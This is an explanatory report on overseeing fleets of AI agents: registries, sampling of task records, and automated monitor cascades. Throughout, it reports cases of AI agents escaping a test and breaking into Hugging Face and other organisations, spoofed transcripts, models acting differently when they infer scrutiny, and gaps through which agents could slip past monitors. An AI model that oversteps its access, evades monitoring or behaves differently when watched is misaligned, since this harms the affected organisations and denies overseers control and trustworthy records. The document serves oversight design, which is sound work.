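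All the public options depend on the agent presenting an identifier, which is a problem in the cases that worry legislators most. Sponsors of both American bills cited the July breach of Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, an investigation by the evaluation group METR found that more than 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 carried out the attack. Five days after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own.

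Warner's registry would not have shortened those five days, because the agents were not acting for consumers on a shopping site and, having escaped from a test, had no reason to present a registration number. An inventory inside OpenAI could have helped its staff recognise the agents sooner, but only if someone had checked it and acted on what they found.

### Listing only the powerful deployments separately

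A registry can use different units for different cases. Under EU drone rules, an operator generally registers once and puts the same number on every drone. Only drones risky enough to need certification, such as those designed to carry people, require individual registration. Canada reached a similar arrangement after an expensive attempt to register every gun. In 1995 the government told Parliament that its firearms programme would cost a net C$2 million, but by 2002 the auditor general expected the cost to exceed C$1 billion. Canada stopped registering ordinary rifles and shotguns in 2012, but it still licenses their owners and registers handguns individually.

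Every company whose agents deal with outsiders could register once, and only powerful or long-lived deployments would need their own entries. Regulators would have to measure a deployment's power across all its copies. Each refund agent in the example handles 20 refunds a day of up to $200 each, so it can pay out at most $4,000 a day, but the 500 copies together can pay out $2 million. A threshold of $100,000 a day would catch them only if it applied to the whole deployment rather than to each agent.

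Lifespan also needs to be measured across the whole deployment. An agent that runs for an hour and passes its notes to a replacement is in effect part of a lasting operation, even though no single copy is old. If the rule counted only the age of each copy, a deployer could avoid registering a deployment that had run for years by restarting its agents every night.

The example company might then have two entries, one for itself and one for its refund agents. The second would list the agents' purpose, their model, the most they can pay out in a day, and a contact who can stop them at any hour. If the company changed the model every month and updating the entry took someone six minutes each time, keeping it current would take 72 minutes a year. Companies could try to stay below the threshold by dividing a fleet among subsidiaries, so the rule should count deployments under common ownership together.

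A deployment can also become dangerous after the company has registered it as harmless. An agent that sorts invoices poses little risk until somebody lets it pay them. The rule should require a new assessment whenever agents get a new tool or a higher limit, and the company's software can trigger that assessment by blocking the new permission until someone has updated the entry.

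## Sampling the records that nobody has time to read

An outsider can use a registry to look up who answers for a fleet, but must read the task records to learn how its agents behave. In the example, the five people can read only 300 of each day's 40,000 records. They might use those 300 to estimate how often agents go wrong, find a particular bad case, or deter misconduct by making it known that a reviewer may open any record. A sample large enough for an estimate may be nearly useless for finding one bad case, so the team should decide what the 300 are for before choosing them.

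### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose the team draws 300 records at random and finds nothing wrong. If a share *p* of all records is bad, a randomly chosen record is good with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all good with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians stop taking a value of *p* seriously once it would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives this test satisfies

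(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this zero-failure rule in a 1983 medical paper, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with a procedure to remember the rule. Their paper gives it for samples of more than 30.

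If reviewers check 300 tasks and find none bad, as many as 1% of all tasks could still be bad, or 400 a day, though the true number may be far lower.

| Clean records | Working days for the team | Highest bad rate not ruled out | Bad tasks a day | Bad tasks a day if reviewers catch 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 1% | 400 | 571 |
| 1,500 | 5 | 0.2% | 80 | 114 |
| 6,000 | 20 | 0.05% | 20 | 29 |
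| 30,000 | 100 | 0.01% | 4 | 6 |

The last column accounts for bad records that reviewers miss. If they catch a share *d* of bad records, *n* clean reviews count as only *n* × *d*, and the limit becomes 3 ÷ (*n* × *d*). Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 then takes 143 days instead of 100. Planting errors for a month narrows the team's detection rate only to between 60% and 78%, so the wait could be anywhere from 128 to 167 days, and the developer may well have updated the model by then.

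*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) applies this calculation to records of agents taking standard tests. To rule out a flaw that affects 5% or more of a test's records, human reviewers who catch 80% of flaws need to check about 75 records and find no flaw. An AI scanner that catches half of flaws needs to check about 120.

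A random sample of 300 records gives the same 1% limit whether the fleet produces 40,000 records a day or four million, because the formula doesn't include the size of the fleet. This makes sampling one of the few kinds of oversight that a small team can keep up as its fleet grows. But 1% of four million is 40,000 bad tasks a day, so a larger fleet may need a stricter limit, which requires a larger sample.

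The rule is pessimistic by design, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when people combine several limits. Suppose the 300 clean records include 75 from each of the four designs. The rule then allows a bad rate of up to 4% for each design, and adding the four limits gives 1,600 bad tasks a day. Applying the rule once to the whole sample gives 400. Both calculations are correct, but the first limits the bad rate of each design, while the second limits only the overall rate. All 400 bad tasks could come from the refund agents, which would mean they get 4% of their tasks wrong.

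The limit rises from 3 ÷ *n* to about 4.7 ÷ *n* if the team finds one bad record, and to about 6.3 ÷ *n* if it finds two. Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a study of agent failures, describes a manual check of 20 randomly chosen test environments, one of which had a wrong answer in its marking scheme. The error rate in that sample is 5%, but the rate among all the environments could plausibly be from 0.1% to 25%.

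### Looking for one bad record

A 1% random sample has a 1% chance of including any particular record. The team reads 0.75% and catches 70% of the errors it reads, so a given bad record has about a 1 in 190 chance of being caught. On average, agents complete about 190 bad tasks for each one the team catches, however fast errors arise. A company can tolerate that if the errors are misfiled invoices, but not if one of them empties a bank account.

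The odds are better when a fault affects many tasks. If the 300 duplicate refunds all fell on one day, the sample would include at least one 90% of the time, and the team would catch one about 79% of the time. The 79% figure assumes that the reviewer can recognise a duplicate, but the record of a second refund may look normal to someone who hasn't seen the first.

Anthropic had to look for very rare cases in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which its own models might have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach before publication had not noticed the break-ins.

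A random sample of 300 runs would have had a 1.3% chance of including any of the six. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have had to read about 55,000 runs, and some runs lasted more than ten hours. Anthropic instead used software to search all the runs. Anthropic says it later widened the search to about 481 million records, and that a first scan picked out 9.2 million of them for an AI model to examine. At six minutes per record, the five people would need 84 years to read those 9.2 million.

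Rare cases therefore call for a search of every record, by software or by following up complaints. A random sample is still useful afterwards for estimating how much the search missed.

### Reading more of what looks risky

A team is more likely to find problems if it spends more of its time on records that look suspicious. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends sampling runs that met tool errors or came close to their length limit. It also recommends sampling successful runs that took surprisingly few steps, because the agent may have found an unintended shortcut.

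Suppose software uses signs like these to mark 2,000 of the day's tasks as unusual, and the team splits its time equally between the unusual records and the rest. Statisticians call the two groups strata, and sampling each one separately is stratified sampling.

| Stratum | Records | Reviewed | Bad records found | Records that each review represents | Estimated bad tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
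| Unusual | 2,000 | 150 | 15 | 13.3 | 200 |
| Ordinary | 38,000 | 150 | 1 | 253 | 253 |
| Total | 40,000 | 300 | 16 | | 453 |

The team found 16 bad records in 300, or 5.3%. A manager who applied that rate to the whole fleet would report 2,133 bad tasks a day, nearly five times too many, because the team deliberately read more of the worst records. To correct for this, the team weights each bad record by the number of records it represents, which is one divided by its chance of selection. The corrected estimate is 453 bad tasks a day, or 1.1%. Horvitz and Thompson published the general method in 1952, and it also works when every record has a different chance of selection. Mohl and colleagues used it after oversampling the records their scanners had flagged.

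The corrected estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many draws, if every record had some chance of selection. If the team never reads ordinary records, it cannot use reweighting to estimate how many of them are bad.

Stratifying made an unusual record ten times as likely to be read as under a plain random draw, but made an ordinary record half as likely to be read. It also made the overall estimate depend heavily on the one bad task found in the ordinary stratum. If the reviewers had found no bad tasks in that stratum, the estimate would have been 200, and if they had found two, it would have been 707. A team that mainly wants an accurate rate should spend more of its time on the ordinary stratum.

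Reviewing the most suspicious records first works well only if bad work looks unusual. *ReplayAudit* (2026) tested this on a related problem, in which a customer checks whether a contractor trained an AI model as agreed. The training had 1,000 steps, and the auditor could repeat some of them to see whether the results matched. For a 90% chance of finding a single corrupted step, an auditor choosing at random had to check 900. Concentrating on the 150 most suspicious steps cut that to 168. But when the corruption left no trace in the signals the auditor used, the same strategy needed 915 checks, slightly more than choosing at random. With ten such corrupted steps, finding at least one took 324 checks, against 205 at random. Someone who knows which signals trigger a review can try to avoid them, so reviewers should choose part of any sample without using those signals.

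A team can also adjust its sampling as it goes, reading more records of the kinds of task that have recently gone wrong. Ordinary confidence limits assume a plan fixed beforehand, and they become unreliable if the team keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) develops limits that remain valid when the team uses earlier results to decide what to read next or when to stop. It also cautions that an auditor with a skewed picture of the tasks may find no problems even if some exist.

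Records of past work can't cover situations the agents haven't yet encountered, which is a particular problem just after an update. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) combines existing logs with a small number of extra test runs in situations that the agent will often face but that rarely appear in the logs. In simulations, including one of autonomous driving, this gave much more accurate estimates of performance when the logs were sparse. An office has far more possible situations than a driving simulator, but the refund team could apply the idea by hand. If the agents will soon handle refunds in a new currency, the team will learn more from a few dozen trial refunds than from another thousand old records.

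### Agents that fail together

The zero-failure rule treats every record as a separate piece of evidence. Agents that share a model and instructions tend to fail together, however, so 50 records from one batch of work may contain little more information than a handful. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*.

Here *m* is the number of records the sample takes from each cluster, such as a batch of tasks under one instruction. The correlation *r* is 0 if records in the same cluster are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they all succeed or fail together.

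Suppose the team reads 50 records from each of six batches, and *r* is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the 300 records are worth about 51 independent ones (300 ÷ 5.9). If all 300 are clean, the bad rate could still be 5.9%, or about 2,360 bad tasks a day, compared with 400 if the records were independent.

Reviewers save time by reading many records from the same batch, because they need to understand the instruction only once. But even if this halved the reading time and let them read 600 records from 12 batches, those would count as only 102 independent records. Reading one record from each of 300 batches is much better, because *m* is then 1 and all 300 count as independent.

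*How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), a study of agents that operate software through its screen, had experts review 3,487 steps from 313 runs, or about 11 steps per run. If steps in the same run had a correlation of 0.1, the sample would provide about as much information as 1,700 independent steps. The true correlation could easily be higher, because an agent that misreads a page early in a run may build on the mistake for the rest of it.

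If the team draws its 300 records at random from the whole day's work, its estimate for that day is sound even when agents fail in groups. The estimate may not hold for other days, because each day is itself a cluster of records that share the same model, instructions and outside systems. If the developer updates the model on Monday night, a clean sample from Monday is weak evidence about Tuesday. Likewise, the 100 days of clean reviews rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 only if the rate stays roughly constant throughout.

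One advantage of clustering is that a single bad record can lead reviewers to the others. Four of the six bad runs that Anthropic found in July were repeats of the same evaluation, and all four attacked the same company. One outside partner had built the environments for all three incidents. Anyone who found one of those runs would have known where to look next, just as the staff in the refund case found 299 more duplicates by searching under one grant.

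A team can also sample whole pieces of work instead of task records. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes that auditors at AI companies examine "contributions", such as a completed experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. One contribution may involve hundreds of agents running at once, but identifiable people directed the work and accepted the results. The auditors question those people, without AI help, to find out whether they understand what they approved. If 25% of contributions would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits.

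Each of these audits takes specialists days to prepare. But for work that thousands of agents produced jointly, 17 good interviews may be more informative than 300 task records taken out of context. The audits would suit the refund agents less well, because each refund is separate and nobody needs to explain how they fit together.

### What factories and accountants already do

Factories have long judged whole deliveries from samples. The tables in the international standard ISO 2859-1 give the number of items to inspect from a batch of a given size and the number of defects at which the buyer should reject it. For a batch of 40,000 items and a quality limit of 1%, a buyer using the standard's lighter general level of inspection checks 200 items and accepts the batch if no more than five are defective.

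A batch with 1% defects passes this test about 98% of the time, but one with 3% still passes nearly half of the time. A single decision therefore protects the buyer only weakly, and much of the protection comes from rules that link one batch to the next. If the buyer rejects two out of five consecutive batches, inspection becomes stricter. If rejections continue under the stricter rules, the buyer stops accepting deliveries until the supplier has fixed the cause.

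A deployer could treat each day's work by one design as a batch. Two bad days out of five would trigger a larger sample, and further bad days would suspend the design. The team would have to agree on those limits in advance, because once one is reached there will always be a reason to keep the agents running. A factory can also keep a delivery in the warehouse until the inspector has finished. Agents that update an internal catalogue could similarly hold back their changes overnight, but the refund agents' payments have usually gone out before anyone draws the sample.

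Financial auditors have a more similar problem, since they also judge a mass of transactions that somebody else carried out. The international standard on audit sampling, ISA 530, requires that every item have a chance of selection and that auditors project the errors they find onto the whole population. Auditors often sample dollars instead of transactions. The refund agents pay out $300,000 a day, so 60 reviews a day would sample one dollar in every 5,000. A $200 refund then has a 4% chance of review, a $10 refund has a 0.2% chance, and any payment of $5,000 or more is always reviewed.

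This directs attention to the largest possible overpayments without anyone having to guess which payments are suspicious. It is poor at finding payments that are too small or missing. A customer who should have received $200 but got $2 is among the least likely to appear in the sample.

A related standard on fraud, ISA 240, requires auditors to make some of their procedures unpredictable, because employees who know what the auditors usually check can hide fraud elsewhere.

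### When the inspected party adapts

Game theorists study this problem as an inspection game, in which one side decides what to check and the other decides whether to break the rules. Suppose that skipping a required check saves a vendor an amount *G* per task, and that getting caught costs it a penalty *L*. If a reviewer reads a share *q* of records and catches a share *d* of violations, the vendor has no financial reason to cheat as long as

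*q* × *d* × *L* > *G*.

With 0.75% of records read and a 70% detection rate, the penalty has to be more than 190 times the gain to deter a violation. If a violation saves a dollar, the penalty has to exceed $190 for each one found, which a contract could easily include. If skipping a check saves $10,000, the penalty would have to be nearly $2 million, and a small vendor might go bankrupt rather than pay it, so the deployer would have to review far more of the tasks where a skipped check saves that much.

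The choice of records also has to be unpredictable. If the team always reviews refunds above $150, anyone who wants to steal will keep each refund below that amount. But the deployer can publish how much it reviews. In the 1960s the mathematician Michael Maschler showed that an inspector can do better by committing to an inspection rate and announcing it than by keeping the rate secret.

The best-known field evidence on deterrence comes from Danish taxpayers. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 people. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent randomly chosen people in both groups letters threatening an audit.

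Both the earlier audits and the letters significantly affected the income that people reported themselves. Neither affected income that employers, banks and other third parties had already reported, because there was almost no evasion to deter. Since third parties report most Danish income, evasion was modest overall.

For a fleet of agents, the finding about third parties may be more useful than the one about letters. If the payment provider independently reports every refund to the company, software can compare those reports with the agents' own records and flag false entries without a reviewer reading anything. Reviewers can then concentrate on what nobody else reports, such as the reasons an agent gave for a refund. The letters threatened audits with a probability of 50% or 100%, so the experiment doesn't show what effect a 0.75% chance would have.

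It is also doubtful whether deterrence works on agents at all, because a subagent that stops running after five minutes has no salary, reputation or licence to lose. However, some models do behave differently when they infer that someone is watching. According to Upstox, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 generally complied more with safety expectations once it inferred that it might be under scrutiny, and described the effect as moderate. A deployer could try telling its agents that a reviewer may read any record. The instruction is easy to add, and the team could measure its effect by giving it to half of the agents, much as the Danish authority did with its letters.

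Anthropic notes that a model may act differently if it recognises that it is being evaluated, which would make the test a poor guide to its ordinary conduct. The same tendency can spoil a sample of records. Reviewers can avoid this by choosing records from ordinary work after the agents have finished. While an agent is working, nothing in the task can then reveal whether a person will read the record, because nobody has decided yet.

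The people around the agents are clearer targets for deterrence, because an employee who writes careless instructions, a vendor who skips tests and a director who runs too many agents can all lose something. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. The paper nevertheless recommends that a failed audit have no effect on anyone's performance review, and that the project instead face limits until somebody fixes the problem. That should make staff more willing to admit what they don't understand, but careless individuals also risk less.

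### Who draws the sample, and from what

None of this arithmetic works if bad records are missing from the list being sampled, which can happen by accident and on a large scale. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, until April 2026, one setting switched off both the safety filters and the logging of flagged conversations for outside contractors who were giving feedback on Anthropic's models. A reviewer who sampled the flagged conversations would have found none from these contractors and might have concluded that they were all behaving well.

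Anthropic's July search for break-ins was incomplete too, because it missed a set of test runs that also had internet access. The company found these runs in August while gathering records for METR, the evaluation group, to examine, and they contained a fourth incident. A larger sample would not have caught it, because those runs were not on the list to be reviewed.

Records can also be false. METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, and 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. If the same share of the example fleet's records were false, a reviewer who read 300 of them would see about 21 false ones and might accept them all as real.

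The deployer can test whether its list is complete by comparing it with a count that the agents don't control. If the payment provider processed 5,000 refunds and the task records account for only 4,940, the team should look for the other 60 before it samples anything. The count should also include subagents, whose records some systems store separately or not at all.

The records must also come from real operation. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) describes two models that predict which of many candidate designs will work. Their error rates on typical candidates were almost the same, 24.7% and 25.2%. But people act only on the candidates that a model ranks highest, and on those one model never failed and the other always did. Agents that make several attempts and submit the best one pose the same problem, because a reviewer who samples all the attempts learns about the typical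 attempt rather than the one the agent selected for the customer.

Someone other than the audited party has to choose the records. Under the comprehension audit proposal, auditors choose what to examine, partly at random, and prepare without telling the people responsible. Those people get too little notice before the meeting to catch up on what they should already have understood. Auditors may not assess work they contributed to or supervised, and they rotate between teams.

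If the deployer stores the records itself, it should send the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the full list, as with the hourly inventory, before the auditor draws the random numbers. Election officials in Colorado draw theirs in public, rolling ten-sided dice to decide which ballots to check. A company and its auditor could do the same over a video call in a few minutes.

Outside auditors also need enough access to draw a sample, and METR's work with Anthropic shows how much the terms of access can vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it did neither. Reviewers who see only such a report can test the company's reasoning but can't check whether its examples are typical.

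In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR access to its internal systems comparable to an employee's, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. Anthropic could remove confidential information, but METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information. For the investigation of the break-ins, Anthropic also agreed to let METR see records from outside the period when they happened and to let employees share confidential information with METR.

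Standards for this kind of access are still voluntary. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* describes two of them. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets conditions for access to systems, data and documents, but not to source code or staff. A four-level scale by Brundage and colleagues requires, from its second level up, that auditors work for at least several months and have authority to interview staff. A company with five people and 2,000 agents could hardly host auditors for months, but it could give one auditor a login that opens any task record.

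The auditor could do a useful check in one day by drawing 59 records at random from those the team had read and passed. At six minutes each, reading them would take just under six hours. If all 59 are sound and the auditor misses nothing, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the team's approvals are wrong. The auditor can't draw that conclusion if the company picks the records.

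## Using automated monitors to select cases for people

If four of the example fleet's 40,000 daily tasks are bad, the five people would catch about one every 48 days by reading 300 records at random. A monitor is software, often itself an AI model, that can read the records of all 40,000 tasks and flag suspect ones for people to review.

Because strong models are expensive to run, deployers often arrange monitors in a cascade. A cheap filter, such as a list of rules or a small model, checks every record and discards those that look harmless. A stronger model checks the rest and selects which to pass to a human reviewer. If the filter costs one cent per record and the stronger model costs 20 cents, running the stronger model on everything would cost the example company $8,000 a day. If the filter sends only 2,000 records a day to the stronger model, the two stages together cost $800 a day.

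### What two AI companies have reported

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report described a monitoring cascade for its employees' use of Claude Code. For more than 90% of employees, an AI supervisor running on Claude Opus 4.5 checked at least 10% of the agent's file edits and commands. Each check also included everything the agent had done earlier in the task, so the supervisor read a larger share of the actions than it checked. If a task has 40 such actions and the supervisor checks a random tenth of them, there is a 98.5% chance that it checks the task at least once. On average, about the last nine actions go unread.

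The supervisor flagged about 10,000 cases a week. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model, discarded common kinds of false alarm, and a tool built on the same model summarised the rest. The output was the summaries plus about 20 full records at a time. Reading every flagged record at six minutes each would take 1,000 hours a week, or about 33 people working 30 hours each. Even if people read 20 records every working day, they would see 1% of the flagged cases.

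OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with GPT-5.4 Thinking, its most powerful model at the time. The monitor reads everything the agent saw and did, including its written reasoning, and the more severe cases go to a human within 30 minutes. Over five months, tens of millions of task records produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, or about seven alerts a day. If there were 20 million records, one in 20,000 led to such an alert. At that rate, the example fleet would get two a day.

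A small team could easily handle so few alerts, but the count doesn't show how many bad cases the monitor missed. OpenAI said the monitor had flagged everything that employees reported independently, along with cases they had not reported. This is mildly reassuring, but employees can report only what they notice, and a monitor is most valuable for the cases that nobody notices.

### Coverage of what?

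The 99.9% is a share of internal coding traffic, and other denominators give lower figures. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Each sent one researcher into OpenAI for three weeks in July and August. The two researchers could see internal code and the monitor's prompts, and they interviewed about a dozen staff.

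They estimated that 99.2% of traffic from internal Codex agents was eligible for monitoring, but only 75% to 94% of all agentic traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was. When the review began, the monitor did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. A technical gap also left about 10% of the eligible Codex traffic unmonitored from May to July. OpenAI's staff had already found the problem and fixed it during the review.

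The example fleet runs 40,000 tasks a day. Coverage of 99.9% leaves 40 of them unread, 99.2% leaves 320, and 75% leaves 10,000. No plausible improvement in the monitor's accuracy could make up for leaving 10,000 tasks unread. The unread tasks are also unlikely to be typical. OpenAI said that the missing 0.1% came mainly from bespoke or local set-ups, and unusual set-ups are the most likely to lack standard safeguards.

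Companies also tend to monitor the work they already consider risky. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially third-party ones. It watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward. After its models' break-ins, it expanded monitoring to most other internal uses of agents built on its strongest models. In OpenAI's July incident, monitors existed but were not running on the evaluation involved.

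The team in the example can measure coverage the same way it checks a list before sampling, by comparing the number of records the monitor processed with an outside count of the fleet's tasks.

### Why most alerts are false

A monitor that catches 90% of bad tasks and flags only 1% of harmless ones sounds good enough. With four bad tasks a day, it produces

true alerts = 4 × 0.90 = 3.6

false alarms = 39,996 × 0.01 ≈ 400.

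The team gets about 404 alerts a day, and fewer than four are real. The fleet does 9,999 harmless tasks for every bad one, so even though the monitor flags nearly all the bad tasks and only a small share of the harmless ones, most alerts are false. This is called the base-rate problem, and doctors face it whenever they screen healthy people for a rare disease.

Reading 404 alerts takes 40 hours, and the team has 30. If it reads 300 of them at random, it opens 2.7 of the real ones and, at a 70% detection rate, recognises about 1.9. That is about 90 times as many as it would catch by reading random records, so even this monitor is well worth having. But the team falls behind by 104 alerts a day. After 20 working days it has more than 2,000 unread alerts, about 18 of them real. If one of those 18 involves a serious loss, the company will have to explain why nobody read the alert.

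The same monitor's alerts would be correct much more often if the agents made more errors. With 400 bad tasks a day instead of four, it would produce 360 true alerts and 396 false ones, so nearly half would be real. A vendor's statement that "half of our alerts are real" therefore means little to a deployer whose agents have a different error rate, and the share of real alerts will fall as the agents improve.

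### Which false alarm rate the team could live with

The table keeps the detection rate at 90% and changes only the false alarm rate.

| False alarm rate | Alerts a day | Share that are real | Hours to read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 404 | 0.9% | 40 |
| 0.74% | 300 | 1.2% | 30 |
| 0.25% | 104 | 3.5% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 44 | 8% | 4 |
| 0.01% | 8 | 47% | 1 |

At 0.74%, the team can read every alert but has no time for anything else. Around 0.25% is a more realistic target because it leaves nearly 200 reviews a day for other checks.

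Fewer false alarms may also make reviewers more accurate, because people miss fewer real problems when real problems turn up more often. A reviewer who has dismissed 99 alerts in a row will be inclined to dismiss the hundredth. Anthropic found something similar when monitors flagged flaws in some of its training environments, the practice tasks on which it trains models. Human reviewers had dismissed the flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A deployer could also have a second person reread a few dismissed alerts each day without seeing the first reviewer's decision.

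The usual way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold for how suspicious a record must look before the monitor flags it. This also lowers the detection rate, but a small team can still recognise more bad tasks. If a stricter setting catches 75% of bad tasks and flags 0.25% of harmless ones, the team gets 103 alerts, three of them real. It can read them all and will recognise 2.1 of the real ones on average, compared with 1.9 at the original setting, in a third of the time. The original setting flags more bad tasks, but the team doesn't get to read some of those alerts.

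A monitor that scores each alert would narrow this difference, because the team could read the 300 highest-scoring alerts instead of a random 300. The team should still set the threshold based on how many alerts it can read.

A cascade can reduce false alarms at less cost in missed cases. In this invented version, the cheap filter is deliberately lenient.

| Stage | Records it reads | Harmless records it passes on | Bad records it passes on |
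|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap filter | 40,000 | 2,000 (5%) | 3.9 of 4 (98%) |
| Stronger model | 2,004 | 100 (5%) | 3.6 of 3.9 (92%) |

Together, the two stages catch 90% of bad records (0.98 × 0.92) and wrongly flag 0.25% of good ones (0.05 × 0.05). The filter has to pass on doubtful records because no later stage will see the bad ones it discards.

The second figure of 5% may be too low. The 2,000 harmless records that reach the stronger model are the ones the filter wrongly flagged, and the stronger model may wrongly flag many of them too. If it flags 20% of them, the team is back to about 400 alerts. A deployer therefore can't multiply two vendors' published false alarm rates to estimate the combined rate, and has to measure the whole cascade on its own records.

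### Reading what the monitor did not flag

Randomly sampling unflagged records is a very slow way to learn how well a monitor catches rare errors. This cascade leaves about 39,900 records a day unflagged, of which 0.4 on average are bad. A team that reads 100 of them a day at random will find a bad one about once in 1,000 days. Even if the monitor caught nothing, the team would find one only about once in 100 days.

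Random samples are much better at revealing common errors that nobody told the monitor to look for. If agents start giving 2% of customers the wrong delivery date, producing 800 bad tasks a day, a random sample of 100 records from the first day will probably include about two of them.

The team can improve its chances by also reading records that scored just below the threshold. If half of the missed cases are among the 400 highest-scoring unflagged records, reading 50 of those 400 each day will find one about every 40 days, compared with about every 2,000 days if the 50 are drawn at random from all the unflagged records. Errors that the monitor fails to detect at all will score too low to be found this way, so the team still needs the random sample.

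If the team spends its whole 30 hours this way, one day might look like this:

| Use of the team's time | Reviews a day |
|---|---|
| Alerts | 104 |
| Unflagged records, drawn at random | 100 |
| Unflagged records just below the threshold | 50 |
| Dismissed alerts, reread by a second person | 5 |
| Planted errors that test the reviewers | 5 |
| Reserve for days with more alerts | 36 |

Actions that need approval in advance would have to come out of the same 300.

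### Testing the monitor on known cases

Planted cases measure the detection rate faster, and they take much less work to use with a monitor than with people because software can check the monitor's answers against the list of planted cases. Running 20 known bad records a day through the monitor gives 400 results in 20 days. If the monitor catches 360, its detection rate on cases of that kind is probably between 87% and 93%. The team should repeat the test whenever the agents or the monitor change.

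Planted cases also show whether the monitor is on. Without them, a log with no alerts can mean either that all is well or that the monitor is off. A setting that switched off filtering and logging for Anthropic's outside contractors affected about 50,000 people, according to The Next Web, and nobody could find the flagged exchanges later without going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic then ran another model, Claude Sonnet 5, over those transcripts. One planted case an hour would have shown on the first day that the monitor was off.

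Real past incidents make good test cases, but there are rarely enough of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a widened search found the four break-ins the company already knew about and no others as serious. The search looked first for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. A search should at least find the incidents already known, but one that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. The four may also have been unusually alike, since they all came from the same partner's environments.

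Human checks of an AI judge's output have the same limitation. In its February report, Anthropic said that it trusted the models that run and score its alignment tests mainly because people had spent dozens of hours reviewing their outputs. If people spent 48 hours on these reviews, at six minutes each, they would have checked 480 judgements. That is enough to notice an error the model makes one time in 50, but too few to rule out one it makes one time in 1,000.

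### A second monitor

Running two monitors is worthwhile to the extent that they miss different cases. Suppose each catches 360 of 400 planted cases. If their misses are unrelated, only about four cases will get past both. If 30 of the 40 cases each one misses are the same, the second monitor adds ten catches and perhaps another 100 false alarms a day.

Two monitors can also help the team estimate how many bad tasks both missed. Suppose reviewers confirm 60 bad tasks from one monitor's alerts in a month and 50 from the other's, with 40 in common. The second monitor caught two-thirds of the tasks the first one did. If it also caught two-thirds of all bad tasks, there were 75 in total. The monitors found 70 between them, so both missed about five. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. When two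 monitors tend to miss the same cases, their findings overlap more and the method underestimates how many were missed.

Models from one developer may well share blind spots because much of their training is the same. In Anthropic's February cascade, the supervisor, the filter, the summariser and the agents were all Claude models. OpenAI says it checks each record several times with different monitors, including older models, which adds some variety at little cost. A deployer that rents its agents from one developer can rent its monitor from another, and use the planted cases to test whether this makes any difference.

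### What outside reviewers found

A company's public description can make its monitoring look better than it is. In METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's August risk report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company was probably right that catastrophic harm from misalignment, where models act against their developers' intentions, was unlikely. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and much less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

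The version METR's reviewers read contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was light, so it does not establish how much weaker. But it does give anyone judging a monitor a reason to ask for cases it missed as well as its success rate. METR's main reason for reassurance will also weaken with each more capable model, while monitors will still need to work.

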